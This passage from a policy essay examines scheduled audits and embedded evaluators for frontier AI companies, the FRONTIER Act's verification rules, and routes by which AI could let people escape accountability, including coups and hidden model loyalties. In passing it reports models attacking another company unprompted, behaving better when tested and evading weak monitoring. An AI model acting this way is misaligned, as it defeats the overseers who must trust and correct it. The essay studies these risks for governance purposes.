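A fixed date also makes scrutiny certain, and certain scrutiny deters misconduct more than severe punishment does. Benjamin Olken tested the effect of guaranteed audits in a 2007 study of about 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would check the project, while the others had about a 4% chance of an audit. The guaranteed audits cut the share of spending that nobody could account for by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28%. The auditors arrived too late to stop any theft, so the expectation of an audit must have caused most of the fall.

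But people can also prepare for a review when they know its date. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before it had to report its debts, and took it back soon afterwards. An AI company could similarly save its riskiest experiments until the reviewers leave. Surprise visits, or reviewers who stay on site, would make that harder.

### What reviewers need

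Reviewers need to be independent, see what the company's own staff see, and publish what they find. The company also has to face consequences if it ignores them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine.

Until recently, outside testers had poor access, often seeing only a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also behave better when it can tell it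 is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with much the same access as an employee. Apollo sells this kind of expertise, but its argument fits what happened at OpenAI.

A review without consequences provides transparency but not yet accountability in Bovens's sense. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such reviews may achieve little if their findings hardly affect decisions.

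### The FRONTIER Act's assessments

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of scheduled review. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would apply the bill's test, which requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, including when the developer uses the model internally.

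| Step | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|
| Verifier sends its report to the company and the government | At least every 6 months |
| Company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations | 14 days after receiving the report |
| Verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | 7 days after the company's reply |
| Company sends the government the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report |
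| Verifier reports that an earlier finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |

The last step would prevent a favourable report from staying in force for months after the facts had changed. The company would have seven days to reply to a supplemental report, the verifier would have another seven to judge the reply, and the government would receive both within 21 days. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. Because the first report would go to the government and the company at the same time, the company could not ask for a softer version before officials saw it.

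If a version of the bill became law on 1 July 2027, a verifier's first report could arrive as late as mid-2029. The department would have until late December 2027 to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, whose first report might take another six months.

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Even a verifier that deliberately hid a danger could not be sued for destroyed property, whatever the amount.

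Verifiers arguably should have some protection from liability. Most probably couldn't pay the damages after a catastrophe anyway, and few organisations would take the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But the immunity goes too far. Limiting liability to, say, two years of fees would preserve some of the deterrent.

The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but it might also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of, leaving the company to guess which ones matter.

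### Scheduled reviews in other laws

Starting in 2028, yearly audits in Illinois will test companies against requirements that depend heavily on safety frameworks the companies wrote themselves, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have the same limitation, but the bill's verifiers would not. If the bill passed, it would probably displace the Illinois audit.

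California and New York do not require outside audits. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, but the developers assess those risks themselves. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories similarly update their own reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed. The AI Office receives these updates and has more power to question companies about their reports than California's emergency services agency does.

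### The pace of releases

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first customers in June 2026, then released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A single six-month report could have covered all three.

Suppose a company releases a model every two months for two years, and each release has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The first review finds a flaw, and fixing it halves the risk of every later release.

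| First review finished | Chance of at least one disaster in 12 releases |
|---|---|
| Never | 11.4% |
| After 12 months | 8.6% |
| After 6 months | 7.3% |
| Before the first release | 5.8% |

A six-month review is considerably better than a yearly one, but three models, perhaps with published weights, are already out by the time it finishes. The bill lets verifiers report more often than every six months, but the companies paying them may prefer that they don't. A better rule would require a report every six months or before any publication of weights, whichever came first.

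Reviews also take time to write. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which judged the company's models as they stood on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The public learned of this possibility 113 days after 15 July. Closer access allowed METR to publish a more current assessment the same day, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, only weeks earlier.

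### What outside reviewers found in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot that came close to a scheduled review of the whole industry. It examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. A common window makes companies easier to compare, and none of them could choose a month that made it look good. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face four months after the window closed.

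Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, and METR has reviewed parts of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report on the risk of catastrophe from automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field since its release.

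That is a reasonable way to judge a model people are already using, but part of the evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model, so that part could not have justified the decision to release it. The review had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the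 public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

A company that is safe because its models are weak will become less safe as they improve. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They described their own review as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

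Preparing these reports also brings out facts that might otherwise have stayed inside the company. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, discusses the August report in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report* and highlights a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. By 15 October six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

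OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same on 12 September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on narrower terms. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

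Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the nonprofit's six-week study, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides which requests for more access to grant. Transluce takes no payment and may report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the unredacted findings.

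Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Goodfire, one of the four assessors, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which may make the models safer but does little to hold the company to account.

None of these pilots has a fixed review schedule. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If either side let the plan lapse, outsiders could not point to a missed deadline.

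### The White House commitments

OpenAI presents its pilots as part of keeping a promise made at the White House on 29 September, when AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. President Trump called this commitment "morally binding".

A company that broke a public promise to hold independent reviews would risk embarrassment but no fine. The Federal Trade Commission might treat the broken promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would have to show that the promise had misled consumers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that failed to hire a verifier would face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

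The accord led to some action before any law could. Less than seven weeks after the signing, OpenAI had contracted four sets of assessors. But each company can interpret the pledge as it likes. Anthropic's version includes employee-like access, which OpenAI's lacks, yet both can say they have honoured the accord.

### Paid auditors, redactions and false reassurance

Reviewers who depend on a company for their income have a reason to be lenient with it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, the organisers assigned auditors at random for some of the plants, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

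The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose its own verifier, and developers would presumably pay them. For the yearly audits, the bill bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient verifier the next year. The department would write separate rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, and Congress's auditors would report each year on how independent the verifiers were. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a levy on developers would protect their independence better.

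Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also says that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better.

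Reviewers can depend on a company in ways that do not involve money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Banks cannot dismiss their supervisors, so Amodei's comparison makes the current arrangement look stronger than it is. The criticism is less convincing as a prediction of what METR will write, since its published reviews have been blunt.

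Deeper access may also lead to more redactions. Anthropic let the lightweight October review be published without redactions. It gave METR far more information for the November study of how far AI was accelerating its research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by giving the government the full report and letting officials challenge redactions that seemed too broad.

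A favourable review can make people less careful. In September 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV Süd, a German inspection company, certified a mining dam at Brumadinho as stable for its client Vale, the mining company that owned the dam. The dam collapsed four months later and killed 270 people. AI reviewers have weaker methods than dam engineers, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the independence of AI evaluation. People can also repeat "METR agrees that the risk is low" much more easily than METR's reasons for doubting the evidence. A headline finding should therefore come with a statement of how likely the reviewers would have been to notice a serious problem.

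Reviewers can also find a problem that never gets fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Those supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would face penalties for misleading the government in its response to a verifier, but the text does not require it to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The department would have to specify in its rules when corrective action becomes mandatory. An emergency order is available only if the danger is imminent.

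Congress could give the verifier's opinion legal force without requiring verifiers to license every model. A developer whose response was judged inadequate in the latest opinion could keep running models on its own servers but could not publish the weights of a new one. Verifiers would then face the same pressure as drug regulators to avoid visible mistakes, and some would probably block weights that were safe to publish. A developer who disagreed could ask the department for a second assessment.

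## Whether people empowered by AI would still answer to anyone

Penalties, records and reviews work only if a court, department or legislature still has power over the people it judges. Most products don't threaten that power, because a carmaker does not become stronger than the state by selling a dangerous car. An AI developer might become stronger than the state if its models can do the work of engineers, hackers and soldiers. A decision about a very capable model may therefore weaken the institutions meant to judge it, and the prospect of a later penalty would then be less of a deterrent.

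Accountability could fail in four ways. A small group could use AI to seize power. A company could become so useful that no government dares to punish it. Governments and firms could gradually stop needing people, so that voters, workers and soldiers lose their leverage. Or people could lose control of the AI systems altogether, which would leave nobody to hold to account.

### Seizing power with few followers

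People who want to overthrow a government have always needed many others to go along with it. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not done so. Within three hours of the declaration, parliament voted to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April.

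Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could make such people unnecessary. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- Somebody inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later buys. The model might then help to build the same loyalty into its successors.
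- A few people could keep for themselves the AI systems that are best at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

Someone plotting a coup would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units did not intervene.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to ban AI systems from helping with coups, and they want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and several institutions to have access to the strongest models.

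*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post first published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It rests largely on gut feeling, as nonplus admits. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. Most of the risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. In both cases, the would-be ruler already controls many of the institutions meant to stop him.

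### A company too useful to punish

A company could escape punishment without plotting to. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) compares AI to cars, which the police need once criminals have them. Similarly, if attackers use AI to find software flaws, defenders need AI to patch them, and auditors, police forces and armies may come to need AI too. For now, customers can choose between several developers whose models are about equally good, but Cotra expects the gap between developers to widen if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

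Cotra's argument is about how fast models improve. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If capability doubles every year, its models are about 1.2 times as capable as theirs. If capability doubles every month, they are eight times as capable, and rival products may no longer protect anyone against them. Cotra worries that the public would then have to rely on Claude for protection from Claude. A government could still fine the company or jail its chief executive, but it would be punishing the company it mainly relied on for defence.

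The market is already concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Anthropic's quick compliance with the Commerce Department's order in June suggests that governments still have power over AI companies. But federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5, after two weeks. In 2030, an official who wanted to punish Anthropic might not be able to go without its models for even that long.

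Governments can also fail to claim power over companies they could still control. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord signed at the White House in September gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Cotra proposes two rules. Companies would have to sell any model that they use internally, so that none could keep the best AI for itself. They would also have to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. Outsiders would have to check compliance with both rules. The rule on selling conflicts with caution, because OpenAI would have had to either offer customers the prototype that broke into Hugging Face or stop using it. Cotra also considers keeping several companies level, but a tighter race would leave each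 of them less time for safety work.

### States that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could become less answerable to their citizens even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its owner asked. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and write and apply the laws. In the United States, income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, so a government that let its workforce fall ill or go untrained would soon run short of money. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing, a government could neglect its people and still be rich and secure. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to lose by ignoring the results.

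Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how strong that evidence is. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the damage appears only after the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil revenue from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and still is. AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because it could also replace the police.

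Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI profits and giving people the money, but citizens living on those payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Limits on AI in government or business would cost money, and countries that refused them could pull ahead. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure the problem, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and to develop AI delegates that would speak for individual people. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

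Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster, in which every change reinforces the next and people rarely organise to resist. He borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, for whom technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects the approach of very powerful AI to cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

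The votes against data centers in November 2026 support Jedlička, because local people noticed a change they disliked and blocked it. But they could only keep the buildings out of their own towns, and developers can build elsewhere. Serious unrest might also persuade a government to adopt the AI surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička is most persuasive about expectations. He recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Officials who believed that AI companies would soon be beyond the law might likewise stop enforcing it, making their belief come true.

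### No one left to question

If AI systems escaped all human control, the people who released them might survive but be unable to stop the harm, pay for it or explain what the systems would do next. If any forum still worked, it could punish those people, but the punishment would have no effect on the systems.

A comment under the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it much easier for the AI systems to take power themselves, because he would have to trust them with the job and could not easily use people to keep them in check. This risk would give a plotter a reason to hold back even if he did not fear any court, unless he was sure his own systems would not turn on him.

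### Reasons to expect answerability to last

Power is still widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and that no company earns as much as 1%. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about 0.06% of world output. Several companies in at least two rival countries are building frontier models, and each has reasons to expose or resist any other that tries to dominate.

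Leaders also depend on their staff, although this does not always make them more accountable. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, the body meant to hold Sam Altman to account, dismissed him as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had more power than the board and used it to reverse the dismissal. As AI takes over more of their work, staff will also have less leverage over any leader.

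The need for new chips is another check. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A government or company that broke with the rest of the world could lose access to new chips. But the chips it already owned would keep working for several years, which may be longer than a seizure of power would take.

Courts have also tried many rulers who once looked untouchable, which gives some comfort. Chun Doo-hwan took power in South Korea in a coup in 1979, and a court convicted him of mutiny and treason in 1996. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and a special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison in 2016. In 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup after he lost an election.

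All three had lost power before anyone tried them. Chun's successors had allowed free elections, rebels had driven Habré out, and too few of Brazil's commanders had backed Bolsonaro for him to stay in power. Rulers usually fall because soldiers desert them, the economy fails or the public stops cooperating. AI could make these events less likely, so past trials are weaker evidence that rulers who did not need soldiers or workers would be tried.

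### Amnesties in Argentina and Brazil

Some rulers use the law to protect themselves before they leave power. Argentina's military government lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and much of its remaining support. In September 1983, weeks before the election that ended its rule, it granted an amnesty for its own crimes, including thousands of killings. The new Congress annulled the amnesty that December. In 1985 a civilian court tried nine commanders, convicted five, and sentenced Jorge Videla, who had led the 1976 coup, to life in prison. President Carlos Menem pardoned him in 1990, but courts later overturned the pardon, and Videla died in prison in 2013.

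Brazil's military government passed an amnesty law in 1979, six years before it gave up power. The law freed political prisoners and let exiles return, but it also protected the officials who had tortured them. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in 2010. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled the same year that the law could not block investigations, but Brazilian courts mostly went on applying it. None of the five military presidents stood trial for the regime's crimes.

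The two amnesties had similar purposes, but Argentina's generals left in disgrace, while Brazil's were still strong enough to set terms. Many of the Brazilian generals' opponents had also gained from the bargain. People who became powerful through AI would probably be in a position like that of Brazil's generals if they ever agreed to step down, because nobody would have defeated them and they could demand immunity in return.

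Trials may also discourage rulers from giving up power. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found in 2018 that leaders responsible for atrocities had become much less likely to go into exile since 1998, when British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. A leader who fears prison after stepping down has a strong reason to stay, and AI might help him do so.

### The penalty for somebody who expects to win

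A person who expects to be beyond the reach of any court discounts every later penalty. This is an extreme case of last-period behaviour, because he does not expect to face the people who could hold him to account again. Suppose a company leader could use a very capable model to take control of a state, and a court would have a 90% chance of punishing him if he failed. The threat of punishment deters him only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that he fails and is punished, exceeds the value he places on winning, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds.

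| Chance he gives himself of winning | Penalty needed to deter him |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 × G |
| 50% | 1.1 × G |
| 90% | 10 × G |
| 99% | 110 × G |

The required penalty grows about 900-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom. No state can threaten anyone with a penalty 110 times as bad as ruling a country would be good for them. The table uses the chance of winning that a person believes they have, so someone who is overconfident is as hard to deter as someone who really is likely to win.

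The threat of punishment deters people less when they expect to gain enough power to escape it. More capable models make this worse because they raise both the value of seizing power and the chance of succeeding. The threat may still deter careless testing and hiding incidents, but fail to deter the decisions that matter most. To a lesser degree, the same problem applies to executives who would never plan a coup, since one who expects her company to become too useful to bankrupt has less reason to fear a lawsuit over a release this year.

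The threat of punishment works far better on the people a plotter needs than on the plotter. A general who would gain only 1% as much as the leader, and who thinks the plot has a 90% chance of success, would be deterred by a threat only a tenth the size of G. This is one reason rulers have found it hard to act alone, and why replacing human accomplices with AI systems would remove much of the law's deterrent effect.

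### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

One response is to have AI systems refuse some orders, as reluctant generals have. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes work, such as government, to refuse illegal instructions. The proposal concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, although scholars still debate the exact definition (Institute for Law & AI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). An agent would be loyal to its user only within the bounds of core constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and think that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

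O'Keefe and colleagues accept that courts should also hold the people behind an AI agent liable. But they think liability protects the public poorly in government work, where immunity often shields officials and the state. In her dissent from the 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a rival. Human SEALs could refuse such an order. O'Keefe and colleagues echo her example in a scenario they call "Cyber SEAL Team Six".

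An agent that refuses to help arrest the opposition stops a president who is 99% sure of success as effectively as one who has doubts. Refusal works before the harm is done, whereas the threat of a trial weakens as the president becomes more confident of winning.

The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that the law already has precedents for this, including Spanish entities that can act in law without full legal personality. She is more doubtful about the engineering, because an agent might appear to obey the law during tests and break it when supervision weakens. The Hugging Face break-in gives her doubts some support, because nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack another company. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, would therefore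 have governments verify that agents obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power.

Agents might also follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns of "legal zero-days", unnoticed gaps in the law named after undiscovered software flaws. A ruler can also change the law. Argentina's amnesty was law when the generals issued it, and an agent that only obeyed the latest decree would have treated it as valid. Agents would need to recognise when a decree conflicts with a constitution, and people disagree about that even in settled democracies. Anyone who controls a model's weights can also retrain it, so the requirement needs an outside inspector to check that the owner has not done so.

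### Records abroad, shared access and early penalties

A decision record cannot help anyone if the person it incriminates can destroy it, so copies held abroad are safer. During Syria's civil war, the nonprofit Commission for International Justice and Accountability had hundreds of thousands of pages of government documents smuggled out of the country. German prosecutors used some of this material against Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence colonel living in Germany, and in January 2022 a court sentenced him to life in prison. Bashar al-Assad still ruled Syria then, and when his government fell in December 2024 he fled to Moscow, where Russia has sheltered him.

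An AI developer could deposit sealed records in two or three countries, and rival companies could keep copies of evaluators' findings. Such records would deter lower-ranking people who may one day travel or change sides, but they would do much less to deter a leader who expects to win. In the earlier calculation, if records raised the chance that a court would punish a failed plotter from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter a plotter who was 99% sure of winning would fall only from 198 times G to 110 times G. Governments can also stop a company from sharing information abroad, as the White House reportedly tried to do with British testers in September.

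Wide access to AI would make unaccountable power harder to gain in the first place. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems. A congressional committee could use them to read thousands of pages of a department's emails, and a court could use them to check a claim about a model's safety without relying on the company that made the model. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) hopes voters will similarly use AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their earlier statements. He also describes a bad scenario in which the state uses the same technology to watch its citizens.

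In the United States, the executive branch has been deciding who gets access to frontier models. It approved each of the first customers for GPT-5.6 in June, and it could have left out Congress and the courts. A law could require that any frontier model the executive uses be available to Congress and the courts on the same day. Even with better analysis from these models, courts would still depend on the executive to enforce their judgments, because the marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

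Penalties deter a plotter most when they apply before power shifts. Suppose Congress made it a crime to train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that preparing such a plot took a year. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding it each month, they would catch it in time about 46% of the time. If every plotter caught this early were punished, the penalty needed to deter one who was 99% confident of winning would fall from 110 times G to about 1.2 times. With a 2% chance each month, it would fall to about 3.5 times. That is still a severe penalty, but few people would value ruling a country as highly as the table requires, and most plotters would also have accomplices who stood to gain much less.

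These figures hold only if someone is willing to inspect and prosecute. If nonplus is right that most of the danger involves a head of government, the suspect may be in charge of the inspectors. A president working with an AI company could, for instance, dismiss a commerce secretary who tried to use the FRONTIER Act against the company. Congress could spread the power by letting state attorneys general bring their own cases and giving its own auditors the right to inspect models the executive uses. It would have to pass such a law early, because a president who already had a plan under way would veto it.
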